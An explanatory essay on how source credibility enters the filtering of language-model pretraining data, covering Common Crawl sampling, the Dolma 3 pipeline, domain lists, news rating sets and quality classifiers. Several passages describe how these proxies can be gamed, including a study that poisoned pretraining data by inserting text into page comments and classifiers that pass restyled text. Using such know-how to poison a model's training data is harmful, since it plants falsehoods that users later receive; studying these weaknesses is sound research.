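# Source credibility in the filtering of pretraining data: how it works, how it is gamed and whose standards it applies

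## How web pages become training data, and where trust in sources enters

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their abilities from text written by people, and much of that text comes from the public web. Developers discard the great majority of web pages and include some of the rest more than once, leaving nearly all of these decisions to software. Source credibility, meaning how far a source's record gives reason to believe what it says, affects these decisions mainly through proxies: lists of web addresses, measures of popularity, and small models called quality classifiers, which score how closely a page resembles writing the developer has approved.

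### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. As Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets*, the model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity to minimise is

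−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

No term in that sum depends on who wrote the document or whether it is true. An invented statistic and a census figure each count once every time they appear.

Post-training follows pretraining and uses instructions, examples and feedback to shape how the model answers. In retrieval, software fetches web pages while a user waits and adds their text to the model's input, without changing the model's weights. A newspaper's correction can therefore change an answer based on retrieval the same day, but it changes what a model learned in pretraining only if the developer trains again on a newer copy of the page.

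Outsiders can follow only some pretraining pipelines. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) observed in *Dolma* that the companies behind GPT-4 and Claude disclosed little about their data, not even the size of the corpus. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, publishes its data and filtering code. It trained its Olmo 3 models on a corpus called Dolma 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this corpus in enough detail for a reader to trace a page from the web to the model. Closed developers may well process their data in a similar way, though this is a guess.

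### What gets crawled

Suppose a regional newspaper reports on lead in a town's drinking water. The page has a table of measurements and reader comments below the article.

A crawler has to fetch the page before anyone can filter it. Most of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 of them used some filtered version of this archive.

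The archive is a sample. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* page states that the crawler does not generally copy whole sites. It favours web domains with a high "harmonic centrality", a measure of how easily a domain can be reached by following links. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* page gives the formula for a domain v as H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), where d is the number of links separating v from another domain u. A domain one link away therefore adds 1 to the score, and a domain two links away adds a half. The resulting rank also determines how many pages the crawler samples from each domain, the engineer Sebastian Nagel wrote in *Mixture of questions* (2023), a thread on the project's mailing list.

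So Common Crawl favours some sources over others before any filter runs, based on the links to them. A newspaper that many sites link to will have more of its pages in the archive than an equally careful one that few sites link to. Baack points out that this method makes domains related to digitally marginalised communities less likely to appear. Common Crawl fights spam but otherwise deliberately avoids curating what it collects, so that researchers can study hate speech, for example.

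Publishers also influence which pages are collected. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site names the crawlers it wants to keep out. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable and on sites it associates with misinformation. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had been 23% in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, compared with under 5% of the misinformation sites.

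By those numbers, the supply of web text is shifting away from credible news. Dolma 3 includes crawls from as far back as 2013, which reduces the effect; a corpus drawn only from recent crawls would be affected more. The shift may not lower test scores. Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper that found almost no loss of general knowledge in models when developers respect such refusals.

### From crawl to corpus

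Ettinger and colleagues give the following counts for the web pages in Dolma 3. The percentages are shares of the starting pool.

| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Starting pool: 104 crawls, 2013 to 2024 | 252.6 billion pages |
| Address filter | removes 0.9% |
| Length rules | remove 40.4% |
| Symbol rules | remove 22.1% |
| Repetition rules | remove 12.5% |
| Line-by-line clean-up | removes 2.8% |
| English filter | removes 2.4% |
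| Sentence rules | remove 3.7% |
| Left after these filters | 38.7 billion pages |
| Left after removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Left after removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Left after removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in training, after quality cut and topic weighting | 3.15 billion |

In **text extraction**, a program strips out the page's code and menus and keeps the prose, often along with the comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) detected comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. When they replaced the comments with test text in offline copies, 71.9% of the insertions survived extraction. A reporter's account of lead readings and a stranger's theory about the water company can therefore end up in one document. Every later score applies to the whole document,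 which is called document-level scoring.

The **address filter** checks each page's web address against lists of banned words, which target spam and pornography. It is the only filter in the sequence based on where a page comes from, and it removes less than 1% of the pool. A site with a long record of publishing fabricated news passes if its address contains none of the banned words.

**Rule-based filters** remove most pages because they are too short or too long, or have too many symbols or too much repetition. None of these reasons depends on the page's source. The filters also delete individual lines, such as "items in cart" or any line with too many digits. They would probably delete the newspaper page's table of measurements, which a sceptical reader would most want to keep, and leave the prose about it.

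**Language identification.** A classifier estimates how likely the text is to be English, and the pipeline drops pages that score below 0.65, even those from a Portuguese newspaper of record. The share in the table is small partly because this filter runs late in the sequence. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied an English filter alone to a sample of Common Crawl, and only 28.2% of the text remained.

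**Deduplication.** Other sites will have copied the lead story. The pipeline keeps an arbitrary copy if they are identical and the most recently crawled one if they differ slightly. The surviving version may therefore be on an aggregator instead of the site of the newspaper that did the reporting. Deduplication also discards the number of copies, which Ettinger and colleagues regard as a weak sign of quality. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their crawls at once, the tenth of an old crawl that survived was worse than the nine tenths they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately gave better results, so they adopted that method.

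A classifier then scores the page's quality by comparing it with documents the developer supplies as examples of good text. Dolma 3's reference set consisted of explanations from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers, a collection of instructions with responses, and two collections of chatbot conversations, with no newspaper, journal or encyclopedia among its sources.

The last step, mixing, sets how often each page appears in training. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages into 24 topics and trained many very small models on different blends of them. They then chose the blend with the best predicted results on a suite of test questions, which had a far larger share of science and software than the web does. Within each topic, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeated the top 5% up to seven times, so the lead story might appear seven times or not at all,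 depending on its score.

The web supplies 76% of the final mix. The rest comes from collections that the developers picked by hand, and they also chose how much of each to use. They included the equivalent of about 2.4 copies of the papers from arXiv, a server for scientific preprints, and about 4.5 copies of a set of mathematical web pages. They used only part of Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, which together make up 0.04% of the text.

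### Credibility, polish and usefulness

In this field, "quality" can mean at least three things: credibility, which depends on a source's record; polish, meaning fluent, well-organised prose; and usefulness for benchmarks, meaning that training on the text raises a model's scores on standard sets of test questions. Soldaini and colleagues concede in a footnote to *Dolma* that "quality filter" is a poor name, because such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological".

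A page can be credible, well written or useful for raising a model's test scores without being the other two. The water laboratory's own results sheet, a column of site codes and concentrations, is credible, but nobody would call it well written, and it will not help a model answer general-knowledge questions. A company that sells household filters might publish a well-written essay about a study that never took place, which would be neither credible nor useful for tests. An anonymous, misspelt collection of school chemistry questions with an answer key could raise test scores, though it has no author whose record anyone could check.

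Of the three, developers measure only usefulness. Penedo and colleagues started from more than fifty statistics about web pages, derived sixteen candidate filters from them, trained a model to test each one, and kept the three filters that most improved an average over eight benchmarks. Their educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, raised scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, from 33% to 37%, and on the school-science benchmark ARC from 46% to 57%. These gains are real, but they are on exam questions, and a page of false claims about a local election would be unlikely to lower a model's scores.

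Classifiers used to filter training data can reward polished style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score enough to pass an educational filter. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) found that stricter filtering generally improved test results but often left models worse at predicting the reference set that the filter was supposed to imitate. It concludes that the scores capture something close to similarity of style or subject. Classifiers can also favor benchmark material. The *Gaperon* team (2025), which developed a family of French and English models, hid 35 benchmark documents in a large corpus and ranked all the documents with four classifiers. The team argues that a widely used classifier from the DCLM project would increase the share of leaked test questions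 in the data it selects.

The scores are still of some use as a guide to credibility, because careful writing and careful reporting often go together, and filters that remove spam also remove a lot of lies. But no step in the Dolma 3 pipeline checks this correlation between the scores and credibility.

### Why filter at all, and why not by hand

Developers filter raw web text partly because it makes poor training data. Penedo and colleagues mention boilerplate, gibberish and masses of duplicates, and suggest that training on unnatural language does harm because people rarely want a model to produce it. The other reason is cost, since a developer who can afford to train on only a fraction of the web wants that fraction to be good.

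The case for filtering to save computing power weakens as more computing power becomes available. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that on one pool of web text the best policy moved from keeping the top 3% of pages towards keeping the top 10% as computing power increased. Mohri and colleagues found that, on a small sample of Common Crawl, models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions. For the full archive, they estimate that unfiltered text could become the better choice once training uses about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly a million times what the larger Olmo 3 model needed for pretraining, so filtering will remain useful for some time.

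Their result is also weak evidence about credibility, because they judged models chiefly by how well the models predicted other text. They acknowledge as an exception that false content could do damage if it looks identical to high-quality data, but they did not find large amounts of such content in Common Crawl.

There are too many pages for people to read. At one minute each, the 9.7 billion left after deduplication would take about 80,000 people a year of full-time reading, and a minute is too short to check a source's record. The Allen Institute spent about $11,300 running the rule-based and language filters over all 252.6 billion pages.

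Anyone can study a selection process this simple and public, and try to game it. According to a post on Common Crawl's blog, search marketers already watch their sites' link scores, hoping to increase their presence in training data. Can people who want to spread false information exploit the same proxies? And whose standards do the proxies reflect when nobody is gaming them, given that a particular group of people chose the blocklists, reference sets and tests?

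## Choosing sources by web address: allowlists, blocklists and popularity

Dolma 3's address filter removes few pages, but other developers have relied much more on web addresses. Some pick sources by hand, some collect pages that Reddit users link to, and most start from a crawl that favours well-linked sites. An allowlist excludes any domain that nobody has judged, while a blocklist lets it in. Nobody has judged the great majority of domains, so this default can affect a corpus more than the judgements on the list.

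### Sources picked by hand

Since 2020 most developers have combined large parts of a web crawl with smaller collections they consider good, such as Wikipedia, arXiv and Project Gutenberg's free e-books, according to Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024). OpenAI did this for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and the research group EleutherAI did it for an open corpus called The Pile. Both repeated some of the smaller collections in training, which gave those collections more weight. *RedPajama* (2024), a project to recreate the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model, lists seven sources: Common Crawl, C4 (a filtered version of Common Crawl), the code site GitHub, Wikipedia, books, arXiv and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

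The developers compile these lists themselves, and they want variety of style as well as quality. Credibility has little to do with some of their choices, such as novels, which may well teach a model to write fluently but which people don't generally read for facts. OpenAI did not disclose where GPT-3's books came from. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) note in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that The Pile's books appear to come from a torrent file of hundreds of thousands of copyrighted e-books. The most common authors are American and British writers, especially of romance, mysteries and children's books.

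A domain outside the hand-picked collections can still enter the corpus through the crawl, but it gets no extra weight based on which site it is.

### Links that Reddit users voted for

In 2019, OpenAI created an allowlist for GPT-2 without having to choose the sites by hand. According to Penedo and colleagues, its corpus, WebText, consisted of pages outside Wikipedia that someone had linked to in a Reddit post with at least three "karma", or net upvotes.

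Reddit's users compiled this list without meaning to. In 2016, 71% of them were male and 59% were between 18 and 29, according to figures that Gururangan and colleagues cite. Their votes show that they liked a post, perhaps because the page was accurate or perhaps because it made them angry. The rule also applies to each page separately, so including one page doesn't help others from the same domain get in, and a domain that nobody posts is absent. The regional newspaper's report on lead would get in only if someone posted it and enough people voted for it.

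The rule stayed in use after GPT-2. OpenAI put WebText into the reference set for the classifier that filtered GPT-3's web pages, and EleutherAI did the same for The Pile with a newer collection, OpenWebText2. Baack objects that Reddit's users are fairly homogeneous and that some links favoured by its toxic communities probably got in too.

### A few domains supply most of the text

WebText is unavailable, so Gururangan and colleagues studied OpenWebText, an open replica. About 3,100 of its 311,000 domains (1%) supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC supplied the most, with 116,000 documents, followed by the Guardian (115,000), the Washington Post (89,000), the New York Times (88,000) and Reuters (79,000). HuffPost had 72,000 and the Daily Mail had 58,000. The top ten domains account for a little over a tenth of the corpus.

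George Wukoson and Joey Fortuna of the media company Ziff Davis found a similar pattern using Domain Authority, a score from the company Moz that search marketers use to estimate a site's prominence. According to a summary by Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, large media companies accounted for 0.44% of Common Crawl and 12.04% of OpenWebText2, a share about 27 times as large. Over half of the domains in Common Crawl had a Domain Authority below 10 out of 100, while 39.4% of OpenWebText2 fell between 90 and 100.

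Ziff Davis had an interest in this result. Wukoson is its lead AI lawyer and Fortuna its chief technology officer, and the company wanted the study to inform its talks with AI firms, as Axios reported in *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data* (2024). It had not yet signed a big licensing deal, and publishers believe that evidence of their weight in training data will help them get paid.

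The counts are still credible, since they fit those of Gururangan and colleagues, who are academics. The interpretation is less reliable. Wukoson and Fortuna argue that AI firms depend disproportionately on premium publishers, which is true of these corpora, but the summary also presents the pattern as developers choosing reputable sources. For OpenWebText2, the developers took what Reddit's users had linked to, and those users favoured premium publishers. The selection rule does not mention publishers. A high Domain Authority also does not show that a site is accurate. Both corpora are old, and although the study found signs that old public datasets still influence new models, nobody outside the companies can check how much.

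Corpora can be lopsided even without an allowlist. Google built C4 from a single Common Crawl snapshot, using filtering rules based only on the text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that a significant portion of C4 came from US government sites. US military sites contributed 33.9 million tokens, compared with 1.2 million from the sites of Britain's armed forces and defence ministry. Some other English-speaking countries' domains were also less well represented.

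To separate the crawler's influence from that of the filters, a researcher needs to know the mix of domains before and after filtering. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides domain statistics for 96 Common Crawl snapshots and the page addresses in three filtered corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX.

### Blocklists

Recent open corpora use addresses mainly to exclude sites. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues adopted part of the setup of RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus, and removed pages from sites on an existing adult blocklist. Gopher's developers, whose model is closed, used Google's SafeSearch to remove explicit content. Dolma 3's banned words serve much the same purpose. Domains that are on no list go on to the next filter.

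Lists made for one kind of harm can miss another almost completely. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *CRED-1*, assembled 2,672 domains, nearly all with known credibility problems, and checked them against Google Safe Browsing, which flags malware and phishing sites. Safe Browsing flagged two of them. They did not test the adult-content lists, but there is no obvious reason those would be better at finding fabricated news.

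Word lists can also remove pages that nobody meant to exclude. C4's developers dropped any page whose text contained a word from a crowdsourced list aimed at pornography. Baack cites research showing that this filter removed innocuous pages from LGBTQ communities.

### The crawler's own ranking

Every corpus drawn from Common Crawl inherits the crawler's bias towards well-linked domains. In the project's early years, other companies, including the search start-up blekko, donated lists of addresses to crawl. Staff told Baack in interviews that since 2017 the project has relied almost entirely on harmonic centrality, the measure of closeness introduced above. This ranking comes from the links that millions of site owners have put on their pages, and no editor compiles it.

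Common Crawl gives every page on a domain the same starting score. It then raises the scores of pages that are new or that it has not fetched for a while, and crawls up to a monthly quota. There is no fixed minimum score, so a domain with few links is unlikely to be selected but is not barred. *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the crawl captured pages from 37.1 million domains that month, while the accompanying link graph contained 134.2 million. Roughly seven in ten known domains therefore contributed no pages. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and collect more junk.

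The choice of measure affects how easily outsiders can manipulate the ranking. Common Crawl also publishes PageRank, the measure that Google made famous:

PR(v) = Σ PR(u)/L(u)

The sum is over the domains u that link to v, and L(u) is the number of outgoing links from u. Each domain passes importance to the domains it links to, so a spammer can inflate a site's score with a cluster of pages that link to one another. Harmonic centrality depends only on distance, and Common Crawl considers it harder to game. Burns (2026) of Common Crawl explains in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* that a link from a central site still helps a lot, because it shortens the path between the linked site and many others.

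Figures from 2017 suggest that the crawler resists link spam. Common Crawl identified 300,000 spam domains that year, which had 2.25 billion hosts (separately named sites within a domain) in its link graph but made up less than 2% of the pages in that October's crawl. Staff also intervene manually when the crawler gets stuck in a network of junk pages.

Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive, because its crawler obeys robots.txt and tries not to overload servers. Facebook, for example, has long blocked the crawler, though Burns names it among the highest-ranked domains, along with Google, YouTube and Wikipedia.

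Links seem to be evidence of credibility for sites that experts have rated. In *A data-driven approach to supporting fact-checking and mitigating misinformation and disinformation* (2026), researchers trained a model to predict expert ratings of websites, and features based on PageRank reduced its errors more than any others. They describe the model's performance on held-out domains as moderate. Part of the correlation may be due to fame, since established outlets attract both links and the attention of raters.

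The number of links to a page is a poor guide to whether it will improve a model's benchmark performance. *Craw4LLM* (2025) compared ways of crawling a collection of 900 million pages, and *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) summarises the results. When the crawler visited the most-linked pages first, the resulting model reached 69.5% of the performance that an ideal selection would have given, compared with 78.1% for random crawling and 95.3% for crawling guided by a quality classifier. The number of links to a page also had a slight negative correlation (−0.11) with its score from the DCLM classifier.

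A developer who selects data to raise benchmark scores therefore has a reason to drop the one widely available signal that tracks expert judgements of trust. Some researchers would rather refine that signal. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) proposes choosing pretraining data by a site's position in the link graph, including how much it connects separate communities.

### Ratings made for news sites

Several organisations employ people to judge the credibility of news sites. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of such ratings. The largest, from the company NewsGuard, covered 8,178 domains. The smallest covered 60, which eight professional fact-checkers had rated by how much they trusted each one. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

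Lin and colleagues then built a combined score:

1. They converted every set of ratings to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).
2. They estimated each missing rating with a machine-learning model, using the ratings that did exist.
3. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation between domains. It captured 68%.

The result covers 11,520 domains. Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, the Guardian 0.75, HuffPost 0.72, MSNBC 0.59, Fox News 0.53 and the health site Natural News 0.00. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings, which are proprietary, though including them changes little.

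The combined score rests on less evidence than its coverage suggests. Lin and colleagues had to estimate the fact-checkers' opinion for all but 60 of the domains. The six sets are also not independent, because the Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites, takes its entries from Media Bias/Fact Check, another of the six. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging does not remove any bias that all the raters share.

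Even raters who rank sites in the same order may disagree about where to set the cutoff. Removing every domain scored below 0.60 would eliminate 80% of the domains rated by the fact-checkers and 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, another rater, partly because the fact-checkers rated mostly dubious sites. Users of the combined score have chosen their own thresholds. In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) call a domain reliable above 0.66, unreliable below 0.33 and "questionable" in between, a group that includes both MSNBC and Fox News.

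*CRED-1*, the source of the Safe Browsing test above, is a newer and smaller dataset that anyone can use for free. Loth and colleagues merged the Iffy index with OpenSources, a list of 825 sites from 2016. Each domain's score depends mainly on its category, which is rated from 0.0 for "fake" to 1.0 for "reliable" and has a weight of 0.50. The Iffy score and the number of fact-checked claims have weights of 0.15 each, and popularity and domain age have 0.05 each. If a signal is missing, its weight is added to the category's. Only 67 of the 2,672 domains had any fact-checked claims, so for most of them the score is largely the old label in numerical form. Loth and colleagues also found that age is a poor sign of trustworthiness, since the median domain is 14 years old, but older domains still get a slightly higher score.

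The datasets and their users treat unlisted domains in three incompatible ways. Lin and colleagues turned the Iffy index into a rating by giving a score of 1 to all 10,132 domains that were not on it, including whatdoesitmean.com, which the fact-checkers had rated 0. Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Trust Reports*, did the opposite in a retrieval system that used the combined score. They gave 0.0 to any domain missing from the dataset and set a threshold of 0.7 for trustworthy sources. If the regional newspaper were missing, it would count as no better than Natural News. Loth and colleagues advise treating an unlisted domain as unknown, which is the most honest option, but a developer must still decide whether to keep or drop the page.

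### Do training corpora use these ratings?

No corpus in the available reviews uses credibility ratings. Penedo and colleagues describe how about a dozen earlier corpora were filtered. They mention language, text rules, classifiers, Reddit votes and adult-content filters, but no credibility ratings. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* identifies only two signals in production pipelines that come from a site's place on the web instead of its text: blocklists by category and links shared on social networks. The closest to an exception is TildeOpen, a European language model whose developers used a regulator's list. Developers of closed models may use ratings without disclosing it.

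Limited coverage is one likely reason. The 11,520 rated domains equal 0.03% of the number in the February 2026 crawl. That percentage understates how much text a list of that length could cover, because text is concentrated in relatively few domains. In OpenWebText, about 3,100 domains supply three quarters of the documents, so a list of 11,520 could cover much of a similar corpus. But the rated domains would cover very little outside news, and the raters concentrate on English-language sites. NewsGuard's data also costs money, and adopting any rater's list would draw a developer into political disputes over the raters.

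### Why a domain is a coarse unit

Rating a whole domain treats everything on it as equally good, which Lin and colleagues concede is rarely, if ever, true. Unreliable sites often reprint accurate stories from agencies such as the Associated Press. A developer that blocked those sites would lose some true reports along with the false ones, though deduplication would probably have removed many of the copies anyway.

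The problem is worst on platforms where anyone can publish. Lin and colleagues excluded twelve domains, including YouTube, Facebook, Medium, Blogspot and WordPress, from their analysis because people do not usually think of them as news sites. Keßler and colleagues left out social networks and video platforms because their content is too varied to classify. Yet Medium and Blogspot are among the most common sources in OpenWebText. A physician's careful blog and a fraudster's can share a domain, and no single score is right for both. Scoring hosts instead of domains would help in some cases. The February 2026 crawl contained 45.5 million hosts on 37.1 million domains, and some platforms give each blog its own host. On an ordinary news site, however, staff articles, guest columns and readers' comments usually share one host.

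Domains also change. A newspaper may cut its staff, a careless site may hire editors, and a buyer can take over an expired domain along with its reputation. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, tested whether a site's recent articles deserve more weight. They had a language model judge the accuracy of articles from 300 domains and used the results to predict Media Bias/Fact Check's rating of each site's factual record. The predictions were right for 90% of domains when every article counted equally and for 95% when recent articles counted more. Weighting recent articles more heavily helps to predict a site's current rating, but a pretraining corpus contains pages from many years. A rating from 2026 may be wrong for pages the site published in 2013, under different editors or a different owner.

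## Scoring documents by how they are written: quality classifiers

A list of web addresses cannot separate a careful page from a careless one on the same site, and it leaves most domains unrated. A quality classifier avoids both problems by scoring the text of each page and ignoring the address. Developers can train one on examples of good text without having to define quality, and since 2019 they have tried encyclopedia articles, books, Reddit posts, chatbot answers and pages that a language model rated as suitable for schools.

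### From examples to a filter

Nait Saada and colleagues describe the procedure in a general form that fits most of these filters:

1. Choose a reference set, often a few hundred thousand documents.
2. Draw an equally large random sample of ordinary web pages.
3. Turn every document into numbers. A popular program called fastText uses the words on the page and, in many setups, pairs of neighbouring words. Other pipelines use an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that a small language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers.
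4. Train a binary classifier to tell the reference documents from the web pages. For any document, it produces a score between 0 and 1.
5. Score every page in the crawl.
6. Keep the top fraction, such as the best-scoring 10%.

The random web pages serve as the examples of bad text, although nobody has read them and some are excellent.

A quality classifier doesn't look anything up when it scores a document. The sentences "The town's lead levels were above the legal limit" and "The town's lead levels were below the legal limit" differ by one word, so they will usually get about the same score.

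### What the score measures

If the classifier were ideal, its score for a document x would be

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding x among text of the reference kind and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it among ordinary web text. Dividing the top and bottom by p_web(x) gives

s(x) = r / (r + 1), with r = p_ref(x) / p_web(x)

The score r / (r + 1) increases with r, so ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio r. The ratio contains no term for whether x is true, who wrote it, or how reliable its source has been.

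Suppose the reference set is Wikipedia and three pages discuss the lead in the town's water. The numbers below are invented, and the frequencies are for documents that read like each page.

| Page | Per million reference documents | Per million web pages | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False article in encyclopedic style | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Accurate article in encyclopedic style | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.80 |
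| Accurate forum post by the technician who took the samples | 1 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A filter with a cutoff anywhere between 0.10 and 0.80 keeps both articles and drops the only first-hand account.

Truth can still affect the score indirectly. False pages will score lower if they tend to contain phrases that are rare in the reference set, such as promises to reveal what doctors are hiding. This effect should be stronger for crude misinformation than for well-written misinformation.

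A page can also score highly just by being unlike the rest of the web. A document with a frequency of 2 in the reference set and 0.1 on the web has a ratio of 20. This is five times the ratio of the encyclopedic articles, although the document resembles the reference set less than they do.

### Wikipedia, books and Reddit's links

Wikipedia was an early standard of quality. *CCNet* (2019) trained a language model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages and scored web pages by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Pages with low perplexity counted as good.

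For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on a reference set of Wikipedia, books and the Reddit-linked pages of WebText. It then selected pages partly at random rather than by a fixed cutoff. For each page, it drew a number from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − s (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). With OpenAI's setting, the chance of keeping a page works out at (2 − s)⁻⁹. In the example above, the false article would have had a 19% chance and the technician's post 0.3%.

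EleutherAI borrowed this method for The Pile, with a looser setting and only Reddit-linked pages as its reference set. *The Pile* (2021) reports that this setting kept 24% of the crawled text, whereas OpenAI's would have kept 6%. EleutherAI chose it because it needed a corpus of a certain size, so the cutoff does not mark where bad writing begins.

Each of these reference sets reflects judgements that people made for another purpose. Wikipedia's editors decide which subjects deserve an article and ask for citations, publishers choose books they think will find readers, and Reddit's users vote for links they like. OpenAI applied these judgements twice, since it also trained GPT-3 directly on the same kinds of text. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered crawl.

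LLaMA and RedPajama used a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, according to a survey of older filters in *AboutMe* (2024). This reference set comes closest to representing credible sources, because Wikipedia's editors are supposed to cite reliable ones. But the classifier learns only how cited pages tend to read, so a dubious page written like them scores well, and being cited does not itself raise a page's score.

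### Instructions and simple explanations

The DCLM project trained classifiers on several reference sets, kept the 10% of pages that each classifier scored highest, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports these results. The middle column shows the average score on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

| Reference set | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU (%) |
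|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 | 25.0 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the middle column is the better guide.

The winning set has two parts. One is OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots. The other is a collection of questions and their highest-voted answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that most of this text is instructions or questions and answers, and little of it resembles an encyclopedia or a book. The set reflects judgements about what a helpful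 answer sounds like, but nobody selected it by checking the answers against evidence.

This could be bad for journalism. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier built to DCLM's design and found that many of the texts it scored at 0% were well-formed and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to associate the news format itself with low quality. That is plausible, since a random sample of the web includes many news articles and the reference set has few, if any. Such a classifier could score the regional newspaper's report on lead below a chatty Reddit answer about why lead is poisonous.

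The DCLM team also tested PageRank, a link-based ranking, as a filter. Smaller models trained on the top 20% of pages by PageRank scored an average of 26.1, compared with 27.5 without this filter and 30.2 with the fastText classifier.

### Ratings by a language model

FineWeb-Edu uses a written standard instead of a collection of good examples. Its developers used Llama 3, a large model from Meta, to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. They kept only the pages this model scored 3 or higher, which reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

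The instructions given to Llama 3 award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear style and freedom from advertising. They focus on primary and middle school level because the developers did not want Llama 3 to favour highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts. They award no points for accuracy or the use of sources. The small model's choices matched Llama 3's well. With Llama 3's ratings treated as the correct answers, it scored 82% on F1, a measure that counts both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped pages.

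NVIDIA's corpus Nemotron-CC combines both approaches. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) first compared the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one crawl. Only 10.1% of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality got that rating from both. Each filter raises benchmark scores, yet they select largely different pages, which suggests that they don't measure a single property called quality.

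Su and colleagues used the disagreement to keep more text. They combined DCLM's classifier with two new educational classifiers, each trained on a different language model's ratings. Each classifier ranked every page from 0 to 19, and the page's final score was the highest of its three ranks. They then continued training a partly trained model on text from each of the 20 levels, compared the results on nine benchmarks, and sorted the levels into five grades.

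Taking the highest score means that a page has to do well with only one of the three classifiers. Su and colleagues also exempted high-scoring pages from the usual rules on symbols and repetition, which had been removing 18% of the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. The exemption raised MMLU scores by about two points, but it also means that a page with a high score skips those filters.

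Other developers have changed the reference set again. *GneissWeb* (2025) pairs DCLM's classifier with one trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model rated as educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025) tested many candidate examples of good text by how training on them affected benchmark results, and kept those that improved them. On the harder ARC questions, a model trained on the resulting selection scored 35.7%, compared with 34.6% for FineWeb-Edu and 25.2% for FineWeb as a whole.

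Quality classifiers usually neglect accuracy, but *Gaperon* instructs its rating model to consider factual accuracy, credible sources and the absence of misinformation, along with clarity, coherence and grammar. The model receives only an extract from the page, so it can catch errors that conflict with what it learned in training but cannot check a new measurement of lead in a particular town. It also gives a single overall grade of low, medium or high, so good prose may make up for doubtful facts.

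### Separate cutoffs for each topic

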